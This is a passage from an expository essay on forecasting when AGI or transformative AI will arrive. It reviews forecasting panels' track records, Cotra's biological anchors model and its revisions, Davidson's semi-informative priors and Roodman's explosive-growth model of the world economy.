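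The forecast date for the easier question, by contrast, was 2028 in October 2022 and August 2028 in July 2026. It may have moved in between, but it did not become earlier over the whole period, even though language models became much more capable. One possible reason is that somebody has to build and test a single system that meets all the criteria, and AI companies have little commercial reason to teach their best model an old video game. A precise resolution rule makes scoring easier, but it can also make the date depend on a test that no longer interests anyone.

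Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong results in forecasting competitions, defined AGI as an AI that can pass a Turing test against an opponent who is in the top 5 percent of people and can consult experts. In January 2023 the team estimated a 31 percent chance of such a system by 2030, 63 percent by 2050 and 81 percent by 2100. Linear interpolation between the 2030 and 2050 estimates gives a 50 percent chance by about 2042.

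Less than three months earlier, the superforecasters had given a 1 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. ChatGPT was released in between and the questions differ, but neither seems enough to explain a gap of 30 percentage points. The two groups were much closer on 2100, at 81 and 75 percent. They disagreed mainly about how soon AGI would arrive, which a good forecasting record on other subjects did not settle.

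### How accurate these forecasters have been

When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the 2022 tournament, it could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 measured AI progress directly, and the forecasters had underestimated progress on all four. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
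| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

General pessimism about technology doesn't explain this, because the same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters predicted hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the formula either.

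The standing panel has erred in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that by late 2025, AI progress on benchmarks had outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations. In spring 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

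These errors suggest that the AGI dates may also be too late. Forecasters who expected slow progress in mathematics and question answering probably expected the same of AGI, and two of the tournament's four criteria closely resemble benchmarks of those skills. The superforecasters made larger errors than the experts and have since revised their views more. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale that ranks technologies by importance, about twice as much as the experts did. In 2022 they expected advanced AI fourteen years later than the experts did. In 2026 they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did, although the definition and many of the participants were different.

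The size of the correction is much harder to work out. The same advances in language models lie behind all four outcomes, so these are not independent tests. Developers can also train a model towards a benchmark, but the panel's definition of AGI requires outperforming professionals in every desk job, including jobs that have no benchmark. There is also no obvious group of better forecasters to follow, because short-run accuracy among the tournament's participants had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

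Another difficulty is that the factors that set the pace of AI may change. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI built them by extending technical trends, and did much worse on politics and culture. If governments or AI companies now decide how fast development goes, a good record of forecasting benchmark results will be less useful, and a forecaster who expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred might still prove about right on AGI.

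The organisers can check the first long-range answers at the end of 2030, by seeing whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Some forecasters outside the panels have already moved to much earlier dates. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, says that after a late 2026 METR report on the pace of work at Anthropic, several of them came to expect that AI would be able to take over AI research in 2027.

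## Dates calculated from computing power: the biological anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put even odds on transformative AI by about 2050. Her date was nearly the same as that of many surveys and panels, but she calculated it by estimating how much computing power it would take to train such an AI, then working out when somebody could afford it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, published on Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky called hers the forecast he found most informative.

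Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated when computers would be powerful enough to run a brain. Cotra also counted the computing needed to find the program, which for a neural network means training it. Training takes far more computing than running the finished model.

### What the model dates

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra told Filan (2021) that she counts AI as transformative only if it makes the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25. To calculate a date, she imagined a single trained model, a far more capable successor to OpenAI's GPT-3, that would have this effect if companies ran copies of it everywhere. The model could be worse than people at some things and better at others. Her forecast gives the year in which a project could afford to train it.

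Transformative AI could come before that year if several specialised systems together changed the economy, or later if developers had enough computing power but lacked the data or simulated environments to train on. Cotra thought her method would overestimate the probability for the first few years, when testing and regulation could cause delays, and underestimate it for the distant future, when researchers would probably have found another route. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra says she would use the output as a rough estimate for 10 to 50 years ahead.

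### From the brain to a training run

The calculation starts with the brain because it is the only available example of general intelligence. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain at normal speed, given the right software. His range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, which includes Moravec's 10¹⁴.

The central estimate is 10¹⁵ operations per second. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal about once a second. The estimate counts each signal as about one operation, though Cotra told Filan that a synapse might do as many as ten. It also assumes that computation inside the neurons doesn't dominate. The brain has about a thousand times as many synapses as neurons, so a neuron would have to do more than a thousand times as much computation internally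 as a synapse does to change the total much.

Many people find this too simple for the brain, which nobody fully understands. Carlsmith looked for other processes in the brain that might add computation, consulted experts and judged most of the possibilities implausible, but his range still spans a factor of 10,000.

Cotra then adjusted the figure for the difference between brains and AI. She divided it by ten because a transformative model doesn't need every human ability, and multiplied it by about a hundred because engineers usually do worse than evolution. An eye, for example, has better resolution than a camera, takes up less space and takes less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but are far more expensive to produce, so the comparison depends on what is measured. The resulting model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the figure for the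 brain.

To get from running this model to training it, Cotra used scaling laws to estimate how much data a model of its size would need. Scott Alexander sets out the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). A model of this power would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, compared with about 10¹¹ for GPT-3. Training it would take roughly

*H* × 10³⁰ FLOP

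where *H* is the horizon length in seconds, meaning roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For a slot machine, *H* is about a second. For starting a company it could be ten years.

Even with *H* at one second, the model would need 10¹⁴ seconds of experience (10³⁰ divided by 10¹⁶), or about three million years. Nobody knew what *H* should be for a transformative model, and Cotra considered it the largest source of uncertainty. It could depend on whether a model can learn to write a good book by learning to write good sentences, or only by writing whole books and finding out whether they were good.

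### The six anchors

Cotra treated short, medium and long horizons as three separate hypotheses. She added three more that use biology differently, and gave each a weight.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that an AI could learn as efficiently as a growing child. A brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the 10⁹ seconds it takes to reach adulthood (about 32 years) performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra considered this total far too low and raised it, partly because human designs lag behind nature's and partly because training GPT-3 had already taken almost as much. In 2022 Google used more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train the language model PaLM, which did not transform the economy.

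The evolution anchor instead counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying that by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra assumed that the average animal was a nematode worm, since nematodes far outnumber other animals.

The genome anchor uses a model as powerful as the brain but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into brains, and researchers might search similarly. Alexander argued that genome length is a poor guide to intelligence, since a Japanese plant has a genome fifty times longer than ours.

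The medians in this table come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the report published in 2022.

| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³² FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
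| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| All of the anchors are much too low | | 10% |

These weights come from Alexander. Epoch AI's guide gives 15 percent to the short horizon and 20 percent to the long one, the reverse of his figures, which would make the date somewhat later. With Alexander's weights, the middle of the distribution falls at about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, roughly 100 billion times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The whole distribution covers about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

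### When someone could pay for it

In 2020, by Cotra's estimate, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price, a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than the world economy produces in a year. Three trends make it more affordable in her model:

1. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
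2. The price of computing halves every two and a half years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
3. The most that anyone will spend on a training run rises to $1 billion by 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy.

If better algorithms also halve the cost every two and a half years, the cost of the 10³³ FLOP run halves sixteen times between 2020 and 2040, eight times from cheaper computing and eight from algorithms. That cuts it by a factor of about 65,000, to roughly $150 billion. A budget of $1 billion in 2025 that doubles every two years reaches about $180 billion in 2040, which would just cover the run. By the same arithmetic, a run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP becomes affordable about four years later. Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress and spending push the date back further.

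Her full calculation gave an 8 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), where she announced the work, she asked people not to spread the key graphs on social media because many of the inputs were still changing.

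### Why the growth rate matters so much

"Effective compute" combines hardware and algorithms by counting how much computing a training run would have needed with the methods of a fixed year. If the requirement is *R*, the largest affordable run is *C*, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the formula behind Moravec's dates gives a wait, in years, of

log₁₀(*R* / *C*) / log₁₀(*g*)

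Cotra's three rates after 2025 multiply out to growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose the largest affordable run is ten million times too small, a gap of seven orders of magnitude:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Extra years if the requirement is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18 | 2.5 |
| 3-fold | 15 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 7 | 1.0 |
| 15-fold | 6 | 0.9 |

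At 15-fold annual growth, even a thousandfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by less than three years. An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power has a larger effect, because a larger model also needs more data. Cotra assumed that data requirements rise with the 0.8 power of a model's size, so training compute rises with the 1.8 power. If the brain's computing power is at the top of Carlsmith's range, 100 times his central figure, the training compute required under the neural-network anchors rises about 4,000-fold. That delays the date by nine years at 2.5-fold annual growth and three years at 15-fold.

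This also makes the agreement between the anchors less impressive. Alexander noticed that four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050, close to the dates from surveys and Metaculus, and wondered whether so many methods were converging on the truth. But at 2.5-fold growth a year, two estimates that differ by a factor of a million produce dates only fifteen years apart. Very different guesses about the computing requirement will therefore give dates in the same few decades, even if none of them is right.

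Alexander changed several inputs, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. His changes partly cancelled out because he assumed faster progress in algorithms but also a slower fall in hardware prices and a spending limit one-tenth as large. Changes that all move the date in the same direction have a larger effect. Hadshar reports that the median became about 2080 when the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament put some of the superforecasters' predictions into Cotra's model without changing her anchors.

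### Cotra's revision to 2040

Two years after finishing most of the work, Cotra moved her median forward by a decade. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave these as her own overall views, which in 2020 had been close to the model's results:

| Transformative AI by | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% (model output) | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | | 50% |
| 2050 | About 50% | 60% |

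Her most important reason was that she now thought less capable AI would be enough. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine learning. If researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist on their own, AI that sped up their work tenfold would cut that to about one year.

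The 2040 date therefore depends partly on a forecast that automating AI research will speed it up. Someone who doubts that it would do so by much has no reason to accept this part of the revision. One commenter on the post objected that computing power, not labour, limits much of the important research, so experiments would run no faster without human researchers.

The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had put weight on long ones because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills efficiently, as a person learns a difficult game or a new branch of mathematics, and that training this ability would take very long tasks. She still saw little evidence that it could be trained with little computation. But an AI that only had to write and test machine-learning code might not need the ability, because there is a huge amount of code to learn from and programs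 give quick feedback. She also added an anchor for a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain.

Other changes were smaller. A dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computing as she had assumed. She now expected profits from AI, and help from AI itself, to speed up research. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' expectations. However, companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products, which pointed to a later date.

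Readers found it odd that, in the new numbers, the chance of transformative AI rises by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year in the 2040s. Cotra explained that developers can increase spending quickly while it is low, but not once a single model costs tens of billions of dollars. A commenter agreed that spending growth must slow at some point, but said nobody can be sure this will happen around 2040, and that allowing for this uncertainty would smooth the curve.

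Cotra also acknowledged incentives that could bias her forecast. A large revision would make her earlier work look bad, which gave her a reason to change her dates too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she rarely heard from anyone who thought her dates were too early. Four years later, Alexander guessed that her dates had become even earlier, without giving a new figure.

### What has happened since 2020

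Alexander returned to the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). His numbers come from John Crox, who in 2025 checked a later version of the model against data and projections from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

| Yearly growth | Cotra's rates after 2025 | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in the largest training runs | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
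| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.5-fold | 10.7-fold |

The two columns cover slightly different years. Cotra expected spending to rise much faster before 2025 than after it, and Alexander puts the total growth in computing that she and the later version's author expected at 3.6-fold a year. He considers their forecasts of spending and hardware prices close to what happened, though they didn't account for developers also running their computers for longer on each model. If computing keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, Cotra's slower rate for the years after 2025 will also be much too low.

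The largest error was in how quickly algorithms would improve. Cotra based her rate mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. It found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because many researchers had worked directly on that narrow problem, and nobody could work directly on a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Her reasoning was sensible, but the change moved her estimate in the wrong direction. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

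Later research found that the measured rate can differ by a factor of ten between tasks. Researchers had already made the easy improvements in image recognition, while the most advanced systems still had much room to improve. The 3.0-fold figure also depends on the tasks measured, so it could be wrong for the abilities that transformative AI would need and current systems lack.

Changing Cotra's algorithmic rate to 3.0 while keeping her other rates the same raises combined growth from 2.5-fold to 5.6-fold a year, which closes a gap of seven orders of magnitude in about nine years instead of eighteen. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had suspected that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it treated rates like this one as fixed instead of giving each a range.

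Crox checked the later version by Tom Davidson, who in 2023 added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and got a median of 2043. With Epoch AI's growth rates, the median becomes 2030. The 2030 date therefore depends on both faster growth and Davidson's feedback loop, and Cotra's original model would not give it.

A rough calculation without the feedback gives a similar answer. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in mid-2020. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth multiplies that by 1.5 million, to about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. At the same rate, developers would reach the short-horizon anchor in late 2028 and the middle of Cotra's distribution in about 2031. Sarma and colleagues found that compute-based models now generally have central dates in the 2030s.

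On this calculation, effective compute also passed the lifetime anchor, 10²⁸, in about 2024. No economy has begun to grow ten times faster, so that anchor was probably too low, although companies might need a few years to put a transformative model to use. Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has failed too, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes. I don't think this follows, because the length of task that a finished model can complete is different from the amount of experience it needs during training before anyone can judge whether a change improved it. If anything, language models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do some tasks that take people hours, which suggests that short-horizon training is enough for longer tasks than Cotra assumed in 2020.

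Critics also disagree about whether she should have given a date. One contributor to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) saw some value in the exercise as private research but thought it was a mistake to publish an estimate with so many caveats. Alexander draws nearly the opposite lesson, because correcting one or two growth rates would have made the forecast look remarkably good six years later. But he knew which rates to correct only after seeing the data. In 2020 the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

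### Whether the brain says anything about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. His first objection was that the computing in a brain, or in evolution, doesn't determine how much an AI needs, because an AI may work completely differently. Alexander illustrates this with a Victorian scientist who observes that the moon travels through space and that ships keep getting bigger, and so predicts space travel for the year when ships become as large as the moon.

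The comparison is unfair in one respect. The moon's size has nothing to do with why it moves, whereas computing is plausibly what a brain does, and more of it has reliably made AI better. Progress since 2020 has strengthened that part of Cotra's case. But Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors still stands, because neither 3 × 10³⁴ nor any other anchor has been confirmed. The only direct test is to build transformative AI and see how much computing it took.

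Yudkowsky's second objection was that Cotra assumed algorithms would improve gradually, while he expected someone to find a new approach that made the old calculation irrelevant. An engineer in 1900 couldn't have built an airliner at any price, so it would have made no sense to ask how much cheaper airliners were getting each year. Yudkowsky concluded that AI would come well before 2050, because researchers facing a thirty-year wait with existing methods would look hard for better ones. He once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

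In Alexander's view, no such break had occurred by early 2026. The closest was in 2024, when developers began letting models use more computing power for each answer, but he judged this change too small to count as a new paradigm. Yudkowsky seems to have been right that 2050 was too late, but mostly because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected.

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that computing will keep getting cheaper. If prices fall for long enough, someone can eventually afford any amount of computing, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the date still has to be calculated after making this one. Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that little evidence supported the forecast of algorithmic progress, and this proved the more useful criticism.

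### Whether computing is the main constraint

Epoch AI's guide gives two reasons for focusing on computing power. Researchers had proposed many of the techniques behind modern AI decades before computers were powerful enough to make them work well. The computing power used for training had also grown about 10 billion-fold since 2010, compared with a 44-fold improvement in image-recognition algorithms. The second reason now looks weaker, because algorithms for the largest models have improved almost as fast as the computing power used to train them.

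Data could be a tighter limit. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update noted that her median model needed about 22 trillion data points, while one estimate put the public text suitable for training at 3.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Video, private text and human feedback could supply more. A review posted with the 2020 announcement had already argued that the framework can handle a data limit, because anyone who thinks data is the constraint can enter a forecast for data instead. That is true, but switching to data gives up one of the method's main attractions, since computing is easy to measure and has a long record.

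A 2022 DeepMind result known as Chinchilla showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. It found that data should grow in proportion to a model's size rather than with its 0.8 power, which raises the data requirement about sixfold for a model 10,000 times the size of GPT-3. Cotra fixed the size of her model by reference to the brain, so in her forecast the finding implied more training and a later date, even though it showed developers how to get better results for the same money. Commenters found it absurd that cheaper progress should delay AI. I agree, because if developers can reach the same ability with a smaller model and more data, the forecast shouldn't hold the model's size fixed.

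Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms he had heard, but in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that the model is still useful for setting limits. At the start of the century, nobody had enough computing power to run a model the size of a human brain. By the end of it, if Cotra's trends hold, developers will probably have enough to reach even some of the most demanding anchors. If data or algorithms then become the obstacle, researchers will have decades and a great deal of money to overcome it. Transformative AI therefore looks likely this century, even if nobody can say whether 2035 or 2065 is the better guess.

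The model's weak point is its upper limit, because having as much computing power as evolution used would not guarantee that anyone could repeat what it did. In *Biological Anchors external review* (2022), Jennifer Lin questioned whether the architectures of the time would scale up to AGI at all. If they don't, developers would need to search for one that does, and the evolution anchor is supposed to cover the computing that search would take. But evolution's 10⁴¹ operations are enough only if researchers can define a set of possible designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer can explore efficiently. Lin points out that nobody knows how to do this.

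## Dates drawn from history: base rates and the growth of the world economy

Cotra's date depends on details about brains, chips and algorithms, and critics disputed most of them. Two of her colleagues at Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson and David Roodman, tried to forecast without such details. They took what psychologists call an outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar cases.

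*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses the record of ambitious research projects to estimate a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2100. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) uses 12,000 years of economic growth. In Roodman's model, world economic output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047.

### Counting the years without AGI

Davidson imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort and computing power went into AI each year and whether AGI existed yet. He asks what probability that person should give to AGI by some later date. AGI here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

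The classic tool for this kind of problem is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose something has the same chance of happening in every trial, but nobody knows what that chance is, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start. After *n* trials without a success, the chance of success in the next one is

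1 / (*n* + 2)

This is the same as assuming one success and one failure before the count began. By the end of 2020, AI researchers had worked for 64 years without producing AGI, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20 percent chance by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is much too high. In 1956 the same rule would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years, which is implausible given how long ambitious projects take. The ten-year figure also rises to 99 percent if a trial is defined as a month instead of a year, although that choice shouldn't affect the forecast.

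His remedy is to choose a more realistic chance for the first year, 1/*v*. After *n* failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(*v* + *n*). Multiplying together the chances of failure for each of the next *m* years, most of the terms cancel, and the probability that AGI still doesn't exist at the end is

(*v* + *n* − 1) / (*v* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule sets *v* to 2, while Davidson's central value is 300. With Davidson's value, and counting from the end of 2020, the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 363/379, so the chance of AGI by then is about 4 percent. The chance of no AGI by 2100 is 363/443, so the chance of AGI by then is about 18 percent. The chance of AGI reaches 50 percent in 2383.

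The 64 years of failure since the 1950s have little influence on this result, since they lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. In Davidson's framework, the failure people sometimes cite as a reason to think AGI must be far off is therefore weak evidence. A probability much below 5 percent for 2036 has to come mainly from a belief, held before anyone had tried, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

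### Where the 1 in 300 comes from

The choice of *v* matters more than anything else, and Davidson bases it on four groups of cases that resemble AGI in some way.

| Comparison | Chance of success in the first year | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | At least 1/3000; cautiously 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | Most |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
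| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first group he lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. To allow for the failed fields that this list leaves out, he cautiously estimates a 25 percent chance of AGI within a century of work. The second group is a check on the method. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and each is given a generous yearly chance of success, the method predicts implausibly many breakthroughs per decade. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

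Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He prefers a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, which puts the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.5 and 9 percent.

The starting year is also open to dispute. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, would add nearly 7,000 failed years and cut the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2 percent. That count gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the 1990s, which involved far more invention. When Davidson weights each year by technological progress, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as only about 139 modern years, and the chance is 3 percent.

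### Other clocks

A calendar year is a crude unit for the same reason, since many more people worked on AI in 2019 than in 1959. Davidson therefore tries two other units. In the first, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He assumes 1 in 300 is right for a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research since 1930. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 percent a year. At that pace, each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half years at the 4.3 percent rate, so the 64 failed years become about 159 and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. The same formula then gives 8 percent.

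The second way of counting trials treats each 1 percent increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system as one trial. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 7 percent if the largest training run that year costs $100 million, and 13 percent if it costs $100 billion. Davidson raises his central estimate to 15 percent after considering biological anchors like Cotra's and giving half the weight to a much later starting point, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable.

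| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

All the figures are chances of AGI by 2036. The faster clocks give higher chances because research and computing power were growing unusually quickly, so more attempts fit into the same sixteen years. Davidson set the weights by intuition, initially giving each clock 30 percent and keeping 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His overall result was 8 percent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 percent, and 20 percent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 percent.

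A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to the method, called it useless because AGI has no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could estimate. Davidson's report partly addresses this objection. He sets the first-year chance by estimating how likely success is over several decades, so it doesn't matter where one trial stops and the next begins. He also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with his simpler model to within a factor of two.

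A more serious problem is that the method ignores AI systems' new ability to write software and solve competition mathematics, which led survey respondents and forecasting panels to move their dates. Rerun at the end of 2026, the calendar version gives AGI a 2.6 percent chance by 2036, down from 4 percent, because six more years have passed without it. The computing version does a little better. If the largest training runs have grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, developers have already reached the level that Davidson's $100 million case allowed for 2036. Another ten years at that pace would add about 10 percent to the chance of AGI. Davidson offered his numbers as a starting point for people to adjust as they saw evidence of what AI systems can do, and that adjustment now matters far more than the original numbers.

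### Growth that reaches infinity

The second method starts from an odd feature of economic history. An economy that grows exponentially expands by the same percentage every year. Over thousands of years the percentage itself has risen, so that the world economy, which once took millennia to double, doubled between 2000 and 2019. A simple equation describes this:

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*¹⁺ᵇ

*Y* is the size of the economy (or the population), *a* is a constant, and *b* measures how strongly size speeds up growth. Dividing both sides by *Y* shows that the growth rate is *aY*ᵇ. If *b* is zero, the rate never changes and growth is exponential. If *b* is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. Starting from a size of *Y*₀, the solution is

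*Y*(*t*) = 1 / (*Y*₀⁻ᵇ − *abt*)^(1/*b*)

The quantity in the first brackets shrinks steadily as time passes. When it reaches zero, *Y* is infinite, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The number of years until then is

*t** = *Y*₀⁻ᵇ / (*ab*)

or one divided by *b* times the current growth rate. Exponential growth never gets there, however fast it is.

Roodman estimates *b* at 0.55 for the world economy, so each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. If the last one took 19 years, the next would take 13, then nine, then six, and infinitely many doublings would occur before about 2060.

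Economists have a good explanation for why a larger economy might grow faster. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but everyone can use the same idea at once. Roodman illustrates the effect with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Doubling the first three is like adding a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology as well quadruples output. Reinvesting this larger output then triples every input, and output rises ninefold.

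Standard growth models avoid the explosion by assumption. In the best-known model, Robert Solow's, technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates that don't depend on the economy. Roodman found that steady growth practically never occurs once output feeds back into every input.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

In 1960 the cybernetics researcher Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to 24 estimates of world population from the birth of Christ to 1958. Their *b* was close to 1, so each doubling took half as long as the last, and the fitted population became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, give or take about five years. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe population would become infinite and wanted to get people's attention.

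The formula did well for a surprisingly long time. In the 1970s and 1980s it was closer than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and population began to fall behind it only around 1993. It then failed quickly, giving almost 11 billion people for 2010, when there were about 7 billion. In the Slovenian report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster's picture was right at the moment it stopped being right. The predicted day has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive according to the same report.

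### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, who had pressed Vinge for details in 1998, published a different reading of the same history in 2000. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) describes Hanson's model as a sum of several exponential curves fitted to two million years of world output. Each curve has a fixed growth rate, and the faster-growing ones start much smaller.

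Suppose one activity starts at 1,000 units and grows by 0.1 percent a year, while another starts at 1 unit and grows by 3 percent. The second contributes little at first, but it overtakes the first after about 240 years, and the growth rate of the whole economy then approaches 3 percent. Hanson's curves correspond to the toolmaking, agricultural and industrial revolutions. He compared the growth rate of each growth mode with that of the last and projected a further one, in which the economy would double in a matter of days.

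No single growth mode leads to infinity, although an endless series of faster and faster modes would. Hanson's version also fits the past two centuries better, because growth should be fairly steady in the middle of a mode. But he had only three modes to extrapolate from, which is too few to infer much about the date or speed of a fourth.

### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman allowed for luck by adding a random shock at every instant to an equation like the one above, using mathematics that financial economists apply to share prices. Plagues, wars and inventions push an economy off any smooth curve, and because an economy's size affects its growth, one early shock can change its whole later path. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019.

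He ran the model many times from the same starting point to produce alternative histories. In one, the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date for runs that begin in 10,000 BCE is 1527 CE.

Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date at which modeled output becomes infinite is 2047. The 95 percent confidence range for that median is 2031 to 2063, though the date in any single run can fall outside it. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity merely possible. These figures all assume that the form of the equation is right, and the range doesn't include the uncertainty about that. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives a finite milestone from the model, a 50 percent chance that annual growth reaches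 30 percent or more by 2043.

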